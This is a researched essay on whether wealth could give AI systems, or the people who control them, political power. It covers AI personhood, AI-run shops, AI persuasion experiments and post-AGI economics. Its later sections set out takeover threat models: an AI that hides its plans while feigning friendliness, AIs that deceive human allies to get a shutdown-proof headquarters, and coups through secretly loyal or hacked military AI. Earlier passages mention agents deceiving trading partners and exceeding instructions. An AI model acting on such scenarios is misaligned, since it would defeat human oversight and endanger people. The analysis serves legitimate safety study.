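Governments have so far taken mostly symbolic steps on legal personhood for AI. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt. The European Parliament suggested the same year that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". In the US, however, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems to own property or serve as company directors. Such bans may not be enough to prevent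 AI personhood. Chesterman thinks that if one country recognised an AI system as a person, others would probably accept its status.

An AI system can do business for a person or company without owning anything itself. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, software can conclude a contract that binds the person or company using it. Luna, an AI system that runs a store in San Francisco, worked this way. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and put the money in the account, and the company is the workers' legal employer, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna had a good deal of operational control over $100,000 but owned none of it, and the founders could have cancelled its debit card at any time.

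Roman law had a similar arrangement called the *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and could trade with, although it legally belonged to the master. Some legal scholars have proposed it as a model for AI systems.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American company law might allow an AI system to control a company with no human owner. A person would set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that required the company to follow the AI system's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has no members, often after 90 days.

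It would be much simpler to leave a human in place. A nominee could own the company on paper and do whatever the AI system recommended, or a trustee could hold money for a stated purpose, such as keeping a particular system running. The AI system would depend on that person, who could die, lose a lawsuit or walk away with the money. It could not sue to get the money back. But a nominee who earned well from the arrangement would have good reason to continue it.

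An AI system can control cryptocurrency without legally owning it, because the network transfers coins for anyone who supplies the right secret key. This can also protect the money from the courts. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, later one of Leading the Future's main donors, sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Enthusiasts then sent it tokens that were soon worth millions of dollars on paper, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. An AI system that controls money can also be talked into giving it away. Another agent, Freysa, guarded a prize fund under instructions never to pay it out, but after 481 failed attempts by members of the public, somebody persuaded it to hand over about $47,000.

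### Spending: who may donate?

Under US election law, an AI system cannot donate in its own name. The statute defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other organisation or group of people, which does not include software. American citizens and permanent residents may each give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Companies may not give to federal candidates but may give unlimited sums to super PACs. Foreign nationals may not give to candidates or super PACs, or take part in a company's decisions about election spending.

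The law also forbids people to donate in somebody else's name. That rule is meant to expose hidden donors, but money managed by an AI system already legally belongs to a person or company. If an AI system runs a firm's finances and recommends giving $5 million to a particular super PAC, and the firm's American directors approve, the firm is the lawful donor. The statute has no rule about software like the one about foreigners. In practice, the law keeps AI systems from donating in their own names, but it doesn't stop them from choosing who gets the money.

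### Persuasion as a substitute for money

Campaigns spend money largely to persuade people. An AI system that was good enough at persuasion could do this directly, and the best evidence that it might comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

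The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
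| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

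In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. An AI system that cannot lawfully donate might therefore get citizens to donate for it, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than writing a cheque to a politician.

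Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months. Among participants who replied when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Kalla and Broockman found similar fading after early campaign contact. An AI system could talk to the same person every week, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

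The setting also favoured the AI systems. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person. All the conversations were in text between strangers, and a canvasser at the door or a trusted friend might do better. None of the experiments measured how anybody voted.

Getting people's attention is probably the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a person's time cost about £2, several times what the AI system raised from each one. Campaigns have the same difficulty, since few voters will spend ten minutes texting a stranger about tax policy. If a campaign has to buy attention, persuasive AI increases what its money can achieve, because each conversation is more effective and far cheaper than one with a canvasser. But the side that can pay to reach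 more people still has an advantage.

Persuasion can replace money when an AI system already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these conversations can shift their views. A developer could gain influence without buying advertisements by choosing which positions its model argues for, even if every campaign had equal access to the technology. A slight bias in a chatbot's answers might never appear in the filings that disclose a super PAC's donors.

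Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and poorer candidates, but they would gain less from it if most people got their political information from one or two chatbots.

### Whose aims would the AI system serve?

Political influence that passes through an AI system may still belong to a person. If a lobbying firm uses AI to draft 10,000 personal letters to legislators, the firm still chooses the aim and can change it. Wealth has always bought this kind of human influence, and AI makes the labour cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

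No public evidence shows an AI system accumulating money or influence for political ends of its own, although AI agents have deceived trading partners and exceeded their instructions in tests and in training. The shop experiments are not examples of this, because Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit and Luna had no evident use for the profit beyond the shop.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that policymakers should already treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They claim only that these systems make important decisions with little human involvement, not that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons. But their examples include screening job applicants and deciding on loans, which employers and banks have chosen to automate. Such systems can greatly influence people's lives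 without having aims beyond those of the organisations that use them.

The hardest case to classify is an owner who formally makes every decision but always follows AI advice. For example, a large foundation's AI adviser might have chosen its investments and political grants for ten years, with excellent results. A trustee would be blamed for wrongly overruling the adviser but not for agreeing with it, so the trustees may eventually approve everything. They could still dismiss the adviser, but they might no longer know enough to judge whether they should, and an adviser that can out-argue a champion debater could probably persuade them not to.

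A second opinion from another AI system would help only if that system made different mistakes. Seymour Cash was supposed to check Claudius's decisions, but it approved most of the lenient treatment that was costing the shop money. Trustees who consulted two copies of the same model could have the same problem.

So far people have observed this kind of dependence only on a small scale, and not in politics. Andon Labs deliberately left nearly all of the shop's decisions to Luna, but its staff stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. One of Luna's employees told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss". People supervise Luna closely because it makes obvious mistakes. If its advice were nearly always good, they would have less reason to do so, and it would be harder to tell whether the owners were still in charge.

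## What does it mean to say that money will not matter?

If people stay in charge of their AI systems and those systems do nearly all the work, many people who follow AI expect money to stop mattering, which would make it pointless to worry about AI fortunes. But they mean different things by this. Some think machines will produce so much that nobody will need to pay for anything. Some think an AI planner will replace markets. Others mean only that saving for life after AGI is a bad idea. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they have very different consequences for whether the rich could still buy political power.

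### Musk's prediction of plenty

In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that money would become irrelevant in 10 to 20 years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*. By July he had settled on the early end of that range, telling The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036", as quoted by Oluka (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*. He reasons that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, so they will have no use for it once machines provide more of both than anyone can consume. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, adds that Musk expects falling prices to become the main economic problem.

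Falling prices would at first make money more useful, since a bank balance buys twice as much when everything costs half as much. Money loses its use only when prices reach zero, and only things that everyone can have as much of as they want have a price of zero.

In the interview transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk calls it "unlikely" that humans will still be in control in ten years, and says it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of a far more intelligent species. But his argument about plenty doesn't depend on this prediction.

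The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". His 2024 essay on AI, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Being able to make enough for everyone doesn't give everyone a right to it. If people have no wages and no other income, a profit-seeking owner of robots has no reason to make anything for them. Khosla proposes a basic income as the solution.

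Paying every American $50,000 a year could become much easier to afford. For about 340 million people, the payments would cost $17 trillion a year, more than half of today's US GDP. If the economy grew tenfold, they would take less than 6% of it.

The Intelligence Curse is pessimistic about redistribution. It cites *The Great Leveler*, a history in which Walter Scheidel traces large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to government choice. However, Khosla's condition requires only that everyone gets enough, and a government could arrange that without making people nearly equal. A harder problem is that governments would probably pay only their own citizens. People in countries without AI companies might get very little, even if American politics allowed abundance for Americans.

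A basic income that cost 6% of GDP would leave the largest fortunes almost intact. Everyone could live comfortably while a few people kept nearly all the money available for politics.

### What stays scarce

Robots could build a million identical villas, but only a few of them could stand on a particular stretch of coast. Musk says that anyone will be able to have anything they can think of, which cannot be true if more people want a villa there than the coast has room for. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things like these coastal villas, which some people can enjoy only because others don't have them.

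When other goods get cheaper, people can spend more on whatever remains scarce. Suppose a town has identical households that each spend $70,000 a year on machine-made goods and $30,000 on land. If the machine-made goods become 99% cheaper, the same purchases cost only $700, which leaves each household $99,300 for land. But the town has no more land than before, so if every household spends its savings on land, the price rises to 3.3 times its old level and no household gets more. Money would no longer matter much for buying machine-made goods, but it would still determine who lives where.

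Status is scarce too, because only one person can be the most admired in a group. It's less clear that money would buy status in a world of plenty. Laine expects people to compete for status through their social connections, and he would advise most people to prioritize connections over money when preparing for AGI.

Political office is scarce by design, and more robots would not add to the 100 seats in the US Senate. If voters still want human politicians, as The Intelligence Curse expects, candidates will compete for those seats and could still use a rich supporter's help. Musk already had plenty of goods and services when he spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, so abundance alone may not stop rich people from spending money on politics.

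Supplies of energy and computing could grow enormously and still run short, because people would find new uses for them. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, while about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 20% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 50 years. Solar farms in space could supply more, but they could not supply everybody at once.

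Long before any such limit was reached, someone would have to decide whose projects came first. A family that wanted a nice house and good medical care might never notice, but a company training its next model would, and so would a government building an automated army. For anyone seeking power, priority access to computing could be worth more than any amount of consumer goods.

Material abundance could weaken money's political power by making people harder to bribe. Hungry people sometimes sell their votes for food, and badly paid officials sometimes take bribes, so people with comfortable incomes should be less tempted. But this protects them only if their income is secure, because a government or company that could stop their payments could threaten them instead of bribing them. Money could also still buy voters' attention, which is mainly what super PACs pay for and which would remain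 scarce because each voter would still have only 24 hours in a day.

### Could an AI planner replace prices?

Money might also disappear if an AI system took over the role of prices. That would be a command economy, in which a central authority allocates resources directly. Laine replies that many parties trading finite resources will need prices, an argument that depends on the information prices carry.

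The economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin to explain how this works in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less, without having to know why the price rose. Hayek argued that a central planner could not gather all the scattered local knowledge that prices bring together.

Advanced AI weakens this argument because it could monitor every mine and factory and constantly recalculate the plan. But it would also have to find out what people want, and people exaggerate their needs when they don't have to give anything up. In a market, they have to give up something else to get what they ask for. One commenter on Laine's essay thinks a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have better ways to learn people's preferences than watching them trade. That might be true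 of an AI that knew everyone intimately, though people might not want a government's planner to know them that well.

Even a perfect planner would need something like prices for its own calculations. Suppose it has 100 units of energy to divide between hospitals, which get h units, and data centres, which get d. It values the results at

40√h + 30√d

An extra unit of energy adds 20/√h in hospitals and 15/√d in data centres. If these amounts differed, the planner could do better by moving energy to where it added more. The best plan therefore makes them equal, by giving hospitals 64 units and data centres 36. An extra unit is then worth 2.5 in either place, and the planner should refuse any other use of energy that is worth less than 2.5 per unit. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who in 1939 developed methods for planning production, discovered that the best plan implies such a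 value for every scarce resource.

So prices could still exist as numbers inside a computer after money had disappeared. The result depends on the weights of 40 and 30, which represent how much the planner cares about each use, and not on anyone's bank balance. If someone swapped the weights, hospitals would get 36 units and data centres 64. Political conflict would then be about who sets the weights.

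In another online discussion, one person argued that somebody has to choose an AI system's goals, and that people with money have always had more say in such choices. Another replied that whoever built the system would choose its goals, and would be unlikely to tell it to give people influence in proportion to their current wealth. The second argument seems stronger once the system is running, but building it takes a great deal of money, so investors might have influence before then.

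The Soviet Union is a partial precedent. Families there often could not get a car or a good flat with roubles alone. Access depended on waiting lists, connections and official rank, and senior officials could use special shops. Inequality continued, but people got ahead more by pleasing the party than by saving money.

Laine accepts that his argument for prices fails if one superintelligence controls the whole economy, which he considers plausible but not the median outcome. One critic thinks the first superintelligence would take control of everything before a second appeared, and that even if there were several, they would agree to pursue a compromise between their goals and wouldn't need to trade. Laine asks why there should be exactly one if progress is gradual. Another commenter expects a period in which several powerful systems with uneven abilities shape what comes next, since today's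 models are very good at some things and poor at others.

Another argument for central control doesn't depend on planners being clever. As technology improves, private projects can do more damage to everyone else, for example by releasing an engineered plague. A commenter on Laine's essay reasons that if humanity survives, it will be because governments intervened far more or people found much better ways to coordinate, and that either would limit what rich individuals could do. This is a reasonable case for tight control of dangerous technologies, but governments can do that without planning the whole economy, as they already do with plutonium.

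If people still controlled a single planner, a ruler or committee would give it orders. Private wealth would then bring little political power, because the owners' claims would be worth only what that ruler or committee allowed.

### Would savings survive the transition?

Musk has also said that saving for retirement "won't matter", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, defended a more careful version of this claim in reply to Laine's essay. He argued that saving money now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, but he did not predict that money would disappear.

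Part of his case is that people who are rich before AGI might not be as rich afterwards. Humans could lose control of the AI systems. The United States and China could fight a war over AGI, or terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. The people who controlled AGI might also redistribute wealth, either to make society more equal or to reward whoever was in favour with the leaders of the AGI project, as judged by AI servants that talked to everybody.

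Another commenter replied that savers should mostly plan for long-lasting futures they can affect, so the chance of everyone dying soon shouldn't change their plans much. Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by saying that savers should still discount for bad outcomes they can't prevent. If savings had only a 50% chance of surviving the transition, $1 million saved would be worth no more than a 50% chance of having $1 million.

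Kokotajlo also argues that the money would add little to anyone's well-being even if it survived. He imagines people buying planets for what houses cost today. Someone who saves half their income now might live in a cheap flat instead of a nice house, and later own a whole planet instead of half of one. He doubts that the other half would make anyone's life much better.

Whether he is right depends on how quickly the benefit of additional wealth shrinks as people get richer. Let w be a person's wealth, measured in houses. If well-being were w/(w + 1), going from half a house to a whole one would add about 0.17, while going from 500,000 houses to a million would add only 0.000001. If well-being instead rose with the logarithm of wealth, each doubling would add the same amount, so both of these changes would improve well-being equally.

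Other commenters suggested that the extra wealth could buy the energy to live twice as long, or computing power to add to one's own mind. Kokotajlo conceded that a whole planet could be almost twice as good as half of one for somebody who valued each extra year equally, even over an extremely long life, though he doesn't value his own life that way.

People who want to influence society have different reasons to save. Kokotajlo thinks money would still be useful for gaining influence after AGI, but that one person's savings would be a tiny share of the total because nearly everyone else would have saved too. He estimated the competing money at about $100 trillion, whereas people now use only billions to try to influence how companies develop AGI.

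The commenter who had defended saving estimated that $1 million is two billionths of the world's $500 trillion of wealth. But less than 3% of today's income goes to broadly altruistic causes, so most of the $500 trillion would not be used to influence the long-term future. The share of influence held by someone who cared about that future might therefore be more than ten times their share of wealth.

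The same commenter compared this with donating the money to AI safety now. The commenter assumed that donors were going to spend $10 billion before the outcome was fixed, and that another $10 billion would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, so $1 million would reduce it by about one in a million. On those assumptions, the commenter agreed with Kokotajlo that donating now was about 100 times better than saving, though other reasonable assumptions could reverse the result.

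Laine agreed with most of what Kokotajlo had written. He had never meant to give advice about saving. His main point was the leverage argument, and he admitted that opening his essay with the slogan about money had been confusing. Kokotajlo concluded that they had been talking past each other. AGI might wipe out most people's savings and still make wealth more powerful for whoever held it afterwards.

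Kokotajlo's argument that savings would be a drop in the bucket also fails for the largest fortunes. Musk became the first trillionaire when SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A fortune of $1 trillion is 0.2% of $500 trillion, a million times the share of somebody with $1 million. If everyone else spent 3% of their wealth trying to shape society and one trillionaire spent everything, the trillionaire would supply about 6% of the total. More money would still be politically useful to a trillionaire who couldn't enjoy another planet, because political influence depends on having more to spend than one's opponents.

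### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI once warned investors, on the page about its structure, that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quoted the line when SoftBank was leading an investment round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. On the same page, OpenAI also advised investors to think of their investment as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*.

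The warning expressed uncertainty and did not predict that money would become useless. It came with a more ordinary warning that investors could lose their entire investment. OpenAI's operating agreement gave them another reason for caution because it put the company's mission ahead of profit, a point made by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

OpenAI (2019) announced a plan to share the returns from AGI, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in and its nonprofit would own anything above that. If a $10 million stake had grown a thousandfold, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit $9 billion. A possible winner of the AGI race had thus arranged in advance for investors' existing wealth not to carry over in proportion, as Kokotajlo describes.

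OpenAI did not keep the arrangement. OpenAI (2024) explained that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors who provided such sums wanted conventional equity, which they have had since October 2025. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer includes the warning about money and says that all shareholders now own ordinary stock. With ordinary stock, the same $10 million stake would become $10 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and received 26% of the shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

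Investors therefore obtained stronger claims on AGI profits as AGI seemed to get closer, which suggests they expect those claims to be worth something. They could be wrong, and an investor who plans to sell before AGI arrives doesn't need to think about what happens afterwards. But the change is a reason to doubt that companies will keep promises to share AGI profits once a great deal of money is at stake.

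If people remain in charge, the various claims have these consequences for the political force of wealth:

| Claim | What it assumes | Does wealth lose political force? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty makes money irrelevant | Machines can meet nearly all material needs, and politics gives everyone a share | Mostly no. Bribery may get harder, but office, land and computing stay scarce |
| A planner replaces prices | One AI system allocates everything | Yes, for private wealth. Power goes to whoever sets the planner's goals |
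| Savings won't carry over | War or redistribution cancels old claims | Old fortunes do, but new ones may be just as powerful |
| Extra money adds little well-being | People can satisfy their personal wants cheaply | No. Influence depends on having more than one's rivals |

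## Does control of infrastructure make wealth irrelevant?

If people gave orders to a single AI planner, private fortunes would be worth only what those people allowed. A more radical claim is that whoever commands the machines directly would have no use for money. Employers pay a mechanic because she could otherwise stay at home, and they pay a power company because it could sell its electricity to somebody else. Nobody has to pay a machine that obeys its controller. If such machines dug up the fuel, made the chips, repaired one another and guarded the sites, their controller would have nobody to pay. A billionaire who opposed the controller would have nothing the controller wanted and would struggle to hire anyone able to stop it.

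The controller could be an AI system, a company or a government. It would need operational control of the machines and not just legal ownership.

### Who can still refuse?

One way to test whether control of infrastructure makes wealth irrelevant is to list what the controller needs to stay in power and who could still withhold each thing.

| Need | Who can withhold it today | When they no longer could |
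|---|---|---|
| Energy | Grid operators, regulators, fuel suppliers | The controller's machines run the power stations and supply the fuel |
| Chips | Chip factories, the makers of their equipment, governments that restrict exports | Machines run the whole supply chain, from the ore to the finished chip |
| Repair | Electricians, engineers, technicians | Robots repair the equipment and one another |
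| Transport | Drivers, ship crews, port workers | Automated vehicles and ports obey the controller |
| Force | Soldiers, police officers and their commanders | Automated weapons obey the controller and can defeat everyone else's |
| Legitimacy | Courts, officials, voters, foreign governments | The controller needs nothing from people who care whether its rule is lawful |

Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to obedience, saves the ruler from having to pay or threaten each person separately. Legitimacy would matter much less to a controller that had secured everything else on the list.

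Money keeps some of its force as long as even one supplier can refuse. The most that a lone supplier can demand is the smallest of three amounts:

maximum payment = min(V, R, F)

The most a supplier can demand is the lowest of three amounts: what the controller would lose without the supply, the cost of replacing the supplier, and the cost of forcing the supplier to cooperate. Suppose a power company can cut power to data centres that earn $100 million a day, and backup generators would cost $5 million a day. The power company can demand up to $5 million a day. If the owner of the data centres could seize the power station at a cost of $2 million a day in guards and penalties, the limit would fall to $2 million. The limit would reach zero only if replacing the power company or forcing it to cooperate cost nothing.

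A controller that had secured five of the six needs might therefore still have to pay a great deal for the sixth. But money can become unnecessary long before the controller is self-sufficient, if threatening people is cheaper than paying them. Slave owners, for example, depended on other people's work but paid no wages for it.

Whoever controls infrastructure can also withhold it from everybody else. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline and paid the criminals about $4.4 million. The criminals used their hold over vital infrastructure to get money because they still needed things that other people sold.

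### Money's role in a takeover

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI system could use money to help it take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, lists six "superpowers" that would help a system do this, including economic productivity, "for making money to spend on taking over the world". In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove any opposition. Money is useful to the system during the secret preparations, when people could still switch it off, but once it can act openly it has little reason to buy anything from them.

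The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. An elephant, for example, has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

Members of the reading group also argued about whether wealth alone would be enough. One worried about an AI system that only traded shares but came to own trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close its electronic markets and require buyers to sign paper documents in person. A third was more concerned about an AI system that ran a shipping company, because it would have the skills to act in the physical world. Governments might not move as quickly as the second person assumed, but financial wealth consists of records that other people keep and can alter. Governments can also seize ships, but they have to physically reach them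 first.

Holden Karnofsky described the period of preparation in more detail in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined AI systems no smarter than people and estimated that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent or buy more hardware.

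The AIs' weakness is that people could turn off their servers. Karnofsky thinks they would need a "headquarters", property where they could run servers without fear of shutdown. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and acquire property in their own names. The authorities would struggle to notice the danger because people would officially own the headquarters. The AIs could then buy more computers, build factories and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

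Each purchase in this story frees the AI systems from depending on someone who could refuse them. With property in an ally's name, they no longer depend on the company that built them. With factories they no longer depend on equipment sellers, and with weapons they no longer depend on a state for protection. However, the story assumes that the AI systems want to take over and that they cooperate with one another. If they didn't cooperate, people could use some of them for defence against the others.

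The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI system is strong enough to gain power over people but still has a use for their labour or a reason to fear them. A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would have little to gain from controlling them, although it might still take resources they needed. Even within the zone, a system could do better by trading with people than by using force, because people would probably retaliate with whatever AI they still had. If there were several powerful systems, people might also ally with some against others.

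Money could therefore stay useful for a long time while people and AI systems still depended on each other. But Bales also considers the possibility that the zone does not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to do without them. AI systems would then switch abruptly from paying people to commanding them, leaving people little time to bargain.

Many people who argue about whether wealth will matter may have different stages in mind. Before anyone controls the infrastructure, money buys computing, labour, property and legal cover, such as a company to act through and lawyers to defend it. During the transition, the controller commands some things and pays for the rest. Once the controller passes the whole test, it no longer needs to buy anything, and other people's money gives them no hold over it.

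Even if money becomes irrelevant by, say, 2040, who is rich in 2030 may still determine who controls the infrastructure. Christiano argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that who holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. But the rich would not necessarily take control, because a government might seize their machines first, or the machines might stop obeying them.

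The order also matters for people who want to prevent a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people adopt them before AGI arrives. After that, the side that is ahead might have no reason to sign.

### Coups without soldiers

A human ruler could also use machines to rule without needing other people's consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that a small group might use AI to take over a country, because the group would not need to pay or persuade the soldiers and officials that earlier coups depended on.

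Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing orders. In August 1991, officials who held many of the highest offices in the Soviet Union tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore work hard to make success look inevitable, for example by capturing a radio station. They would not need to convince machines that simply obeyed orders.

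Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile describes three ways to gain control of military AI. A head of state could have systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Developers could give systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the next generation of AI. Or a group with a large lead in hacking could break into many military systems at once and disable them or turn them against the government.

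These routes require very different amounts of money. A president who already commands the armed forces might only need to change whom their machines obey. The head of an AI company would first have to build systems that the armed forces wanted to buy, which takes a lot of money. Governments are the more obvious danger if wealth doesn't matter, but company leaders become more dangerous as they get richer.

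Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene, so a coup might succeed well before an army was fully automated. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces might insist on safeguards before handing weapons to AI, though competition between great powers could push them to hurry.

In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter objects that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI. The plotter couldn't easily use people to oversee it at the same time, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to seize power. The refusal test for human rulers should therefore include the machines, because rulers who no longer needed soldiers would still depend on the machines that replaced them. The commenter adds that if the machines did hand power to the plotter, that would be some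 evidence that they followed instructions.

### When wealth has met force

The British East India Company shows how a business can turn trade wealth into political power. By the 1750s it had forts and soldiers in India, and it bought Bengal's cloth largely with silver from Britain. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. The Company won the battle of Plassey mainly because Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, held back his men in return for the throne. Bengal's richest bankers supported the plot. In 1765, after the Company had won another victory the year before, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then buy Bengal's cloth with those taxes and no longer needed to bring in much silver.

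The Company promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year for this right, although its troops had just beaten his. The emperor's grant made the Company's rule look lawful to landowners and officials whose cooperation it still needed. The Company stopped paying him within a decade, once he had become less useful.

But the East India Company always needed soldiers. It employed more than 200,000 Indian troops when much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the following year.

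Without an army, Russia's richest man could not protect his fortune from the state. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the main owner of the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. Armed agents arrested him on his plane in October 2003. The government demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil-producing business in December 2004. Western banks had planned to finance a bid by the state-controlled company Gazprom, but they withdrew after a Houston court intervened. An unknown company won the auction instead, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company a few days later.

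Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded the former shareholders of Yukos $50 billion, but Russia refused to pay. Their claim has value only in countries where a court will enforce it against Russian property.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Russia still formally owned the money but could not use it, because the Western financial institutions that kept the records obeyed their own governments. Those governments could not reach the gold in Moscow. Russia continued the war because it still had its army, factories and oil, and it could sell the oil to China and India.

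This supports the view that physical control matters more than financial claims when the two conflict. It doesn't show that a ruler with enough force can do without money. In 2024 the city of Moscow offered each new recruit 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000, to join the army. Russia could have conscripted more men without such bonuses, but its 2022 mobilization had angered the public and led many to flee the country. Clive and the Russian police also relied on people who had to be paid or persuaded. No ruler has been able to replace nearly all of those people with machines, so the last stage of the argument has no real precedent.

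### The Texas grid pause

Governments can sometimes stop very rich companies without arresting anyone. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which operates most of its grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had completed an audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that applicants had to disclose their financing, their expected power and water use, and who owned and controlled each project. ERCOT postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of applicants.

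Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the regulator had earlier asked 377 data centre companies about their power and water use, and only 28 had replied. The companies had less reason to ignore the questions once the state could refuse them electricity for not answering.

Large users in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) gives the state's record demand as 91 gigawatts. The requests are more than five times that record, so the queue probably includes many projects that nobody will build. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays, compared with more than 1,800 projects in the queue.

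The order had large gaps. It did not cover places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or data centres that brought their own power. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle". Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to restrain the industry. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said it hoped the audit would separate responsible users of water and energy from the rest, which suggests it did not feel very threatened.

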